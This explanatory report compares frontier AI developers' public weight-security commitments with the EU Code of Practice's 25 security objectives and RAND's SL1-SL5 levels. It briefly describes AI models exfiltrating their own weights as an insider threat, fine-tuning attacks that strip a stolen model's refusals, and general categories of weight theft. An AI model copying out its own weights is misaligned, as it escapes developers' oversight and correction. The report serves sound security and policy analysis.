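# How AI developers' commitments to protect model weights compare with the security objectives of the EU Code of Practice

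## Model weights, the EU Code and the developers' documents

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The third, Safety and Security ("the Code"), applies only to developers of the most capable models. To protect model weights from theft, developers who sign the Code commit to stating which attackers they defend against and to meeting 25 security objectives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others also publish their own documents on how they protect their models' weights, and some of these documents predate the Code.

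### What a thief gets

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly, first until the model predicts its training text well and then until it answers the way its developer wants. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. The software that does this is a small part of the system. The weights are the product of the computing time, data and research that went into the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without its developer.

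Copying the weights is also quick. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. They would fit on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in about four and a half hours.

Most customers never have access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and get text back. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can log or block it, limit the number of requests, or close the account. The developer can't do any of this when a thief runs a copy of the weights on other machines.

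*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of safety measures that developers can choose from, and theft of the weights would weaken some more than others. Monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs happens on the developer's servers, so it wouldn't apply to a stolen copy, and neither would restricting access to vetted users. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so a stolen copy would keep the refusals, but the thief could remove them with further training. The Code lists such "fine-tuning attacks" among the pressures that safeguards should withstand. Keeping harmful material out of the training data probably holds up best, since the stolen model never learned it, though a thief with the right data could try to train the model on it.

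The developer also cannot undo the theft. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it, but readable weights work without any system the developer controls. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and once several copies exist, nobody can confirm that all of them are gone. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can correct the version on its own servers but not the stolen copies. A regulator that orders a model off the market cannot remove those copies either.

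The harm has limits. Running a large model takes expensive chips and people who know how to use them, which rules out many thieves, though not a state or a well-funded company. The harm also shrinks as other developers catch up. The Code's security commitment reflects this. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download, and it ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

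### From "adequate" protection to the Code

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties apply whether or not a provider signs the Code of Practice. Systemic risk is, roughly, risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do harm at scale across the EU. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the security duty applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product.

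The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure computing effort. The experts who chaired the drafting were unhappy with that threshold. In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote for only about 5 to 15 providers and warn that the threshold could soon take in hundreds of models. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025. A company can have several models, so the gap between this figure and the chairs' 5 to 15 providers is smaller than it looks, but the chairs were worried about how much the number would grow.

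Article 55 does not define "adequate" protection for model weights. It does not specify which attackers the protection should stop or which controls a provider must install. According to Soder and Prović, legislators left this open deliberately because they feared that detailed rules would be out of date before they applied. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but they can take years, so the Code supplies it in the meantime.

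Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, meaning a formal European standard, exists. Following such a standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will assume it is complying with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this presumption as a benefit of following the Code, although Article 55(2) attaches it to harmonised standards. Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could follow the Code and still have to justify its security to regulators.

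Signing the code still has practical advantages. The European Commission says on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that comply in other ways. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and Soder and Prović expect regulators to examine those means more closely.

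The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but the AI Act still applies to Meta (Euronews, 2025).

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could act against providers only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the first date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafting chairs named as typical of the class.

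The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

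### What the developers publish

The oldest documents are policies that developers adopted voluntarily and can change when they choose. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and, according to its Transparency Hub, updated the policy in February 2026. Under this policy, stronger security and stricter conditions of use take effect when a model reaches a certain capability threshold, such as being able to help produce biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar policies.

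Developers' compliance documents came later, prompted first by a California law. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported it, arguing that a law would keep developers from quietly abandoning such commitments as models grow more capable or competition increases.

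Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains in force as the company's view of best practice, which may go further than the law or differ from it. Neither the December announcement nor the Transparency Hub mentions the EU Code in connection with the compliance document, but a change in the risks it covers hints at a connection. In December, Anthropic listed those risks as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 the list on the Transparency Hub also included harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic widened the document with Europe in mind.

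OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document is both the company's framework under the Californian law and the "publicly available summary" of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and presents the new document as an application of the relevant parts to particular legal duties. The new document still refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of who decides on a release.

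Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities and safety test results. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover threats, the protections in use and the company's reasons for continuing. Outside parties review these reports. The Code's equivalent is the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office before or around a model's release. For its most capable models, the signatory must then send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for a model whose capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) are unchanged. OpenAI's version of that exception applies to a model whose capabilities have not "materially" changed, which gives the company more discretion.

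### Plans, commitments and descriptions

A sentence about security in any of these documents can state a plan, a commitment or the developer's current practice. The three are worded similarly, so readers can easily credit a developer with a control that it only intends to build.

Plans are the least binding statements a developer makes. A signatory's Model Report describes new protections that it intends to add for future models, and the EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) says the AI Office will understand that this information may change. A developer that drops a plan may have a good reason and has not broken a promise.

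A commitment is worth more because it can be broken, but its value also depends heavily on its conditions. OpenAI commits to assessing its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, which anyone with the assessment dates could check. It is harder to hold Anthropic to its commitment to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, because nothing is due until then and Anthropic runs most of the tests that would show whether the model has reached it.

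Descriptions of current practice are the most informative about a developer's security today, but they don't commit the developer to continuing the practice. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, that "two-party controls" protect its models, so one person cannot get access without a second person's agreement. If that was true in July, it was a real protection then, but a company could remove such a control in August and its page would merely be out of date. How much a description tells readers also depends on its exact wording. OpenAI writes that access to the interfaces that reach its unreleased weights "is rate limited and subject to monitoring", which is a statement of fact. In the same passage it writes that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which would be true even of a company that never logged it.

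Under the Code, a signatory's framework describes measures "implemented and planned" together, and a developer may phase in its security as its models become more capable, so a control's appearance there does not show that it exists yet. But signatories also commit to implementing what they have put in their frameworks, and the AI Office can ask about statements there that would be only descriptions on a company's website. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework does not clearly have the same standing where it goes beyond the law, even though OpenAI presents it and its framework under the Code as together describing its practices.

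The Model Report gives the fullest account of present practice, since a signatory must describe there all the security measures it has implemented and how they stop the attackers it has named. Signatories send this report to the AI Office. The public gets summaries, and CSET criticises the Code for requiring these only under limited conditions. OpenAI calls the list of protections in its own summary "non-exhaustive", so a control missing from the public text may still be in place, and may well appear in the Model Report.

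## What the Code requires for security

The Code's security commitment, Commitment 6, adopts the AI Act's requirement of "adequate" protection and makes it more specific by requiring that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release be acceptable. The duty covers the model's whole life, including development before release.

Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them in its framework. It may develop, market or use a model only if the risks meet those criteria, with a safety margin for protections that fail or that attackers get around. Under these rules, poor security could be a reason to hold a model back, but the signatory is the first to judge whether its own security is adequate.

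A signatory first names the attackers it means to stop (Measure 6.1) and then puts protections in place against them (Measure 6.2).

### Naming the attackers

The Security Goal is the signatory's list of attackers, which must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code introduces these with the word "including", which its glossary defines as marking a minimum, so a signatory can add to these but can't leave any out.

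The glossary defines outsiders as attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. The definition fits a serious criminal group or a hired team, which would be far less capable than a large intelligence service.

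Insiders can be people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. The glossary's examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that exfiltrate their own weights. Accidental leaks also count as insider threats.

The Code does not define "other expected threat actors". Hostile states would be included, but Measure 6.1 does not require a signatory to name them. The signatory does have to consider its models' current and expected capabilities. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that no government wants its weights, but a developer with less capable models might have that argument accepted.

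The choice determines how strong every other protection has to be. A control that would hold off ten professionals for several months could fail against a state with more people, money and time.

### The 25 objectives

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to implement "appropriate" protections that meet their Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. The word "including" makes the appendix a minimum, so a signatory could implement every control in it and still not meet its goal. A signatory whose Security Goal names a state as a threat would probably need controls that the appendix doesn't list.

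Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives in five groups, each with a listed measure.

| Group | Objectives | Listed measures, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| General security (4) | Prevent unauthorised network access; reduce the risks from social engineering, from malware and misused portable devices, and from software vulnerabilities | Multi-factor authentication and other access controls; email filtering; rules on removable media; regular software updates |
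| Unreleased parameters (6) | Account for all stored copies; prevent copying to unmanaged devices; prevent unauthorised access in transport and at rest, in temporary storage, and in use; prevent unauthorised physical access | A registry of copies; access management with alerts; encryption; decryption only to memory that does not persist; confidential computing; restricted and inspected sites |
| Interfaces to unreleased parameters (4) | Prevent unnecessary access; reduce the risks from vulnerabilities and data leakage, from exfiltration of parameters, and from insiders or compromised accounts | Explicit authorisation; security review of interface software; limits on output rates; few people with access through interfaces that are not hardened |
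| Insiders (4) | Protect parameters from hostile people seeking work-related access; make staff aware of insider threats; reduce the risks of self-exfiltration and of sabotage | Background checks; staff training; sandboxes; checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance (7) | Get independent validation if internal expertise is inadequate; validate network and physical access management, network software, and defences against insiders; make it easy to report problems; detect suspicious activity; respond to it | External reviews; red-teaming; bug bounties; personnel integrity tests; reporting channels; detection tools; a security team |

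The Code's security objectives differ in strength. Seven call for "prevention", including of unauthorised access to weights in storage and in use. Eight call only for "reduction" of a risk, such as the theft of weights through a software interface or self-exfiltration by a model.

The difference between preventing a risk and reducing it is probably smaller than it looks. No control stops every attack, so "prevention" can only sensibly mean prevention against the attackers in the Security Goal, and a trivial reduction in risk wouldn't meet that goal either. But under the text, a signatory would have a better defence if its model escaped from a reasonable sandbox than if it let outsiders copy weights off a disk.

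Signatories may phase in the protections as their models become more capable. Each signatory's framework must outline which protections it will need at each of its own risk tiers, which are mostly levels of capability. The AI Office can therefore compare a developer's security with the developer's own plan. However, Measure 6.2 does not set a timetable or specify which objectives signatories can meet later.

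### Replacing a listed measure

Every entry in Appendix 4 consists of an objective, followed by "through (a)" and the listed measure. For example, the objective of the first entry on unreleased parameters is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", and the listed measure is a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations that store parameters.

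A developer may do without a registry of model copies if it achieves the objective another way. For example, its systems might create and delete thousands of copies a day as they move models between data centres, so a registry would always be slightly out of date. Samwald and colleagues mention a signatory's "organisational context and digital infrastructure" as a possible reason for using a different method.

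The developer might encrypt every copy and keep the keys in one central service. A machine would then have to request a key to read the weights, and the service would log each request. This is a good control, but it is not yet a valid replacement, because the log would only show which machines had opened the weights. An encrypted copy on a forgotten backup drive would never appear in it, so the developer still couldn't account for *all* copies.

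The developer could close the gap by automatically scanning its storage for weight files and reporting where they are. If the scan covered every device, it and the key service together should achieve the objective. The developer would then justify the replacement in its Model Report.

The developer can't drop the registry to save money without replacing it. The replacement has to achieve the same objective, so better guards at the data centre wouldn't be enough.

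This flexibility helps in a field where a specified product could be obsolete within a year, and the Code's recitals encourage signatories to find more efficient ways to reach the same level of security. But it also makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can ask whether a registry exists, but judging whether an alternative is as good takes an engineer with inside knowledge.

### Firm and loose wording

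Most of the appendix's requirements are loosely defined, but a few contain numbers. Encryption must have at least 256-bit security, and signatories must check at least every six months which people and software may access the weights through an interface.

"As appropriate" appears in five of the 25 listed measures: encryption, confidential computing (running the model inside a protected area of the hardware), external security reviews, red-teaming (staged attacks on the developer's own systems) and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws). The encryption entry requires weights to be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", but "always" and "as appropriate" seem to contradict each other.

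The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" more strictly than the word sounds. Measures must be suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and the definition does not mention cost or convenience. According to the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the recitals also require proportionality, so a signatory with a less dangerous model can argue for less stringent measures.

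The phrase qualifies the listed measures, not the objectives. A developer may decide that confidential computing isn't appropriate for its hardware, but it still has to prevent unauthorised access to the weights while the model is running.

A signatory must justify itself in the Model Report when it deviates from a listed measure. But if a measure is to use confidential computing "as appropriate", a signatory that decides it isn't appropriate could say that it has not deviated and owes no justification. It would still have to explain how its protections as a whole meet the Security Goal, and to keep a record of key decisions in case the AI Office asks. Even so, the Model Report might not explain why the signatory decided against confidential computing, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

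In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) similarly argues that, for AI safety in general, providers partly define for themselves what compliance means and do not have to disclose those choices as decisions. This is only partly true of security, because signatories have to justify their replacement measures. The argument applies better to the five measures that include the words "as appropriate".

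The Code is even less precise about timing. Software updates, site inspections and external reviews must be "regular", red-teaming must be "frequent", and tests of staff integrity must be "periodic". The glossary defines none of these words. A company could call its external reviews regular whether it commissioned them every three months or every three years. The Code uses "at least every six months" where a fixed interval is intended, so it would be hard to argue that the other entries imply one.

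"Unreleased" is the most consequential word the Code leaves undefined, because it limits the two groups of objectives on parameters and interfaces, which together contain ten of the 25. It almost certainly refers to weights that the public cannot download. Commitment 6 applies until the weights are published or securely deleted, and selling access through an API is neither. If "unreleased" meant models that are not yet on the market, the ten objectives would stop applying at launch, when the weights of most commercial models are still secret and worth stealing. The same ambiguity affects developers' own documents, where "unreleased models" could easily mean only models before launch.

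*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office, shows how regulators settle such questions. It interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for risk, by starting from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considering the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The same method would give "unreleased" the broad meaning above. It would not produce a number for "regular", but it would rule out intervals so long that the reviews were useless.

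More direct guidance would help. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), the drafting chairs urged the AI Office to keep advising providers on how to comply as the technology changes. Signatories and the AI Office discuss the Code in a joint taskforce. CADE's short account of the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), lists the monitoring of models after release among the subjects covered but does not mention protection of the weights.

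### The exemption for models behind the open frontier

The exemption from Commitment 6 covers a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing such a model, because a better one is available for free and will probably remain so. Hosting platforms can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the sharing of weights as irreversible.

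The exemption would hardly matter if open models were many years behind. They are months behind:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months, a figure from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate, from the length of tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months.
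- On cyber skills the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

Suppose a developer launches the world's best model in January and an open model overtakes it in June. Commitment 6 stops applying to the January model about five months after launch, even if thousands of companies still use it. If the developer launched a better model in May, that one remains covered. The open model has to be better, not merely equal, so the protected period should be a little longer than the lags above.

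This has a limited effect on a developer that stays at the frontier, because the same data centres, staff and access systems usually protect its old and new models, and it would have little reason to weaken them for older weights. A developer whose best model is less capable than the best open one may have no obligations under Commitment 6. Frontier developers' smaller and cheaper models may also be exempt, because the glossary requires these comparisons to use individual versions of a model, not whole families.

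Much depends on what "inferior" means, and the Code has no test for it. The gap between open and closed models varies with the date and the measure used. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though Raschka put it only 93 days behind. Those two figures for Kimi are compatible, since one measures points and the other time, but they give very different impressions of how close the models are.

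Models can also be better at one thing and worse at another. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), open models scored highest in two of four stages of cybersecurity work, closed models in one, and the two tied in the other. The best open and closed models were never more than 0.04 apart on scores that ran up to 1.00, too little to rank them. It isn't obvious which of those models, if any, would be "inferior".

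The better reading is that an open model must be ahead in every capability that could cause systemic risk. The aim of Commitment 6 is to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in the light of systemic risk. A closed model that is worse than an open one at writing essays but better at designing pathogens would still be worth stealing, so Commitment 6 should still cover it. A signatory could argue for a looser reading because the text refers only to "capabilities".

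A developer can skip some of the Code's other duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and for this the Code sets a proper test. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on all relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must allow for uncertainty in the comparison. Applying the same test to the security exemption would remove most of the room for argument about when it applies.

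The exemption doesn't depend on who made the weights public. Read literally, it would apply even if a thief posted a leading model online, ending the developer's duties for that model and exempting every weaker model in the industry. This fits the exemption's logic, since the weaker models would be less worth stealing, but a regulator might not accept it while the host sites were still trying to remove the files.

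A model exempt under the Code can still fall under Article 55 of the AI Act, which has no such exception. A developer could reasonably argue that very little protection is "adequate" for a model with a better free substitute, but the Code does not guarantee that the AI Office or a court would agree.

### Grading what developers write

Four grades are enough to compare a developer's public text with an objective in Appendix 4:

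- *Matched*: the text describes a control, or commits the developer to one, that would achieve the whole objective. It can be the listed measure or a suitable alternative.
- *Partly matched*: the text names a specific control but covers only part of the objective, omits a detail on which the control depends, or describes only a plan.
- *Vague*: the text mentions the subject but no control that a reader could identify.
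- *Silent*: the text does not address the subject.

The grades apply to the text of a developer's commitments, not to its actual security. A developer that repeats a listed measure with the qualifier "as appropriate" gets "partly matched", because the reader can't tell whether the developer has decided the control is appropriate.

Public summaries tend to list several protections in one sentence. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the Code in which the protections for unreleased weights include encryption, limits on unmonitored internal access and "insider threat mitigations" (METR, 2025). A hypothetical developer might write: "We keep a secure register of every device and location that stores our model weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and take appropriate steps against insider threats."

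On accounting for stored copies, this sentence is matched. It describes the listed measure and covers every device and location.

The developer's commitment to encrypt weights in transport and at rest is graded "partly matched". Encryption is the right control, but it only works if the keys are safe, and in this commitment the developer doesn't specify how strong the encryption is or where it keeps the keys. The grade would rise to "matched" if the developer added that it uses 256-bit encryption and holds the keys in dedicated secure hardware.

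The developer's commitment is vague on all four objectives about insiders. "Appropriate steps" could mean background checks, a training video or something else, and it is unclear whether the developer counts its own AI models as insiders.

The Code does not address access to weights in use. A model's weights normally have to be decrypted before it can run, so encryption in storage and in transit does not protect them once they are decrypted.

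Other assessments have used finer scales. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management standards in AI and other high-risk industries. The weights make it possible to calculate total scores and rank the companies. The Code assigns no weights to its 25 objectives, and adding up the four grades would be misleading, because failing to mention email filtering is a much smaller omission than failing to mention self-exfiltration.

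## The RAND security levels and their place in the Code

To interpret a Security Goal, readers need to know how capable the named attackers are and what it takes to stop them. For this, the Code's drafters first chose the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation. RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest class it should stop. Two drafts of the Code set SL3 as the standard for every signatory, but the final text lets signatories set their own goal.

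### How RAND built the scale

RAND first defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skills behind an attack. Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target, and would probably count as OC3 if it committed itself to stealing from one company.

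*Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, drawing on the literature and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. Some are routine, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribery, hidden devices, an armed break-in or even a military takeover. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

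Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represented the rough likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible, and placed the protections against a vector in the lowest security level whose attackers could use it. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so the protections against them start at SL4 or SL5. RAND also revised each level on the experts' advice, for example by adding layers of defence in case one failed.

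A score covers one operation, so it understates the danger from attackers who keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The five levels

For each level, RAND lists benchmark controls, which are its estimate of the minimum a system at that level would need. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

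| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the benchmark controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multi-factor authentication; a log of who had access; encryption of the weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers; encryption keys in a key management system; mandatory external reviews |
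| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Confidential computing; limits on output enforced by hardware; four independent layers |
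| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND regarded the two lowest levels, SL1 and SL2, as ordinary good practice. A company meets much of SL1 by using modern platforms and cloud services, and SL2 mainly requires applying the industry's best practices without gaps. Many organisations already had many of these controls. SL3 is a bigger step because it is the first level that covers insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. The cost and effort rise significantly with each level.

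SL4 relies on confidential computing, which was not ready for production use in mid-2024, though the experts thought it feasible in the near term. SL4 may also require changes to how data centres are set up. RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It thought that no off-the-shelf product could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

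Researchers published the first standard for SL5 in 2026. It gives engineers a specification to build to, but it is not evidence that any company has reached SL5.

### One kind of attack at each level

An attacker might exploit a flaw in a developer's software to run their own code on its machines. The breach of the password manager LastPass began this way, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

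At SL1, the attacker is an amateur using ready-made tools that search for known flaws. Reasonably frequent software updates stop most of these attempts. An SL2 company updates more often, checks that its machines have installed the updates, and pays outsiders to report flaws it has missed.

At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker may have a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. Installing updates faster doesn't help, because no update fixes the flaw yet. To leave fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit, RAND recommends that the code that handles the weights be small, offer only simple functions and use as little outside code as possible. It also recommends a second, independent layer of defence behind that code.

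The attackers SL4 is meant to stop have many zero-days and may have techniques years ahead of public knowledge. At this level, RAND therefore does not rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and calls for building the most important limits into specialised hardware. The developer's security team must also be able to find zero-days itself.

At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Those copies are harder to protect because customers reach them over the internet. RAND called for more research on how to run models commercially at this level and suggested developing special hardware modules for the purpose.

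None of this would stop an employee who takes a bribe. RAND warns that extra spending on one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with SL4 software defences and SL2 protection against insiders is not at SL3.

### Why a level is not a checklist

A company that calls a system "SL3" is claiming that the system can probably stop the attackers in OC3. The benchmark controls are evidence for that claim, but a company could install all of them and still be wrong, for instance because it overlooked a less secure copy of the weights. A company could also reach SL3 with somewhat different controls. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says they should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them.

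The claim can also become false even if the company's controls don't change. The experts scored what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND expected the feasibility of some attack vectors to change substantially. If criminal groups acquire abilities that only states had in 2024, a system that met SL3 then could fall short of it. This seems likely in software security, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

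At the higher levels, it is less certain that a system can stop the attackers it is meant to stop. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally on SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 controls would be enough against everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Two companies could therefore both claim SL4 in good faith and have quite different security.

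### What protecting the weights leaves out

RAND limited its 2024 report to the weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. The weights fill terabytes, so an unusually large transfer can reveal a theft, and most people who work with a model don't need to be able to copy them. A model's design is much smaller, and an engineer can memorize it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. They can be in code, documents, messages or people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to pass one on. The RAND team identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to five levels of attacker capacity.

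The main protection is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. This burdens researchers much more than encrypting a file does. ISL3 introduces formal classification of information and separate network segments. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, and some of the measures could take years to prepare.

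Stolen insights are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model. But a state or large company with enough chips could train one and keep using the insights in later models, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

The second and third drafts of the Code protected "associated assets" along with the weights, and both gave unreleased algorithmic insights as an example. In the final Code, the ten objectives on unreleased models and their interfaces are about parameters. Its general objectives, such as preventing unauthorised access to the network, would also protect research secrets, but a signatory could meet all 25 objectives without compartmentalising what its researchers know.

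### SL3 in the drafts of the Code

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added SL3 to the Code because respondents to the first draft had asked for more concrete security measures. Signatories would have to defend against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", and implement a list of minimum controls. The draft encouraged signatories to work towards SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their weights.

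Some respondents found this too prescriptive. In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept SL3 but turned most of the controls into "illustrative examples". Signatories had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and could largely choose how. The wording changed from "benchmark", which in RAND's terms is the list of controls, to "security goal", which is to stop a class of attackers. The third draft therefore used the level as RAND had intended.

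The same draft was stricter about attacks by states. A signatory that could "reasonably foresee" attacks by OC4-level adversaries had to research and implement protections in line with at least SL4. Frontier developers would probably have struggled to deny foreseeing such attacks, so SL4 might in practice have become the requirement for them. Less than a year earlier, confidential computing, one of SL4's main controls, had not been ready for production use.

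The final Code replaced the fixed level with each signatory's own Security Goal.

| Text | Target | Listed controls | States as attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | SL3 benchmark | Required as a minimum | SL4 or above encouraged if the signatory expects them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least SL3, or equivalent | Mostly examples | At least SL4 required if the signatory reasonably foresees them |
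| Final Code, July 2025 | The signatory's own Security Goal | Required unless the signatory achieves the same objective another way | Included only if they are "other expected threat actors" |

RAND's name remains only in Measure 7.3(3)(c) of the final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). When a signatory explains in its Model Report how its protections meet its Security Goal, it must also say how closely they follow international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance. A signatory can meet this requirement by comparing its protections with a different standard, without mentioning a RAND level.

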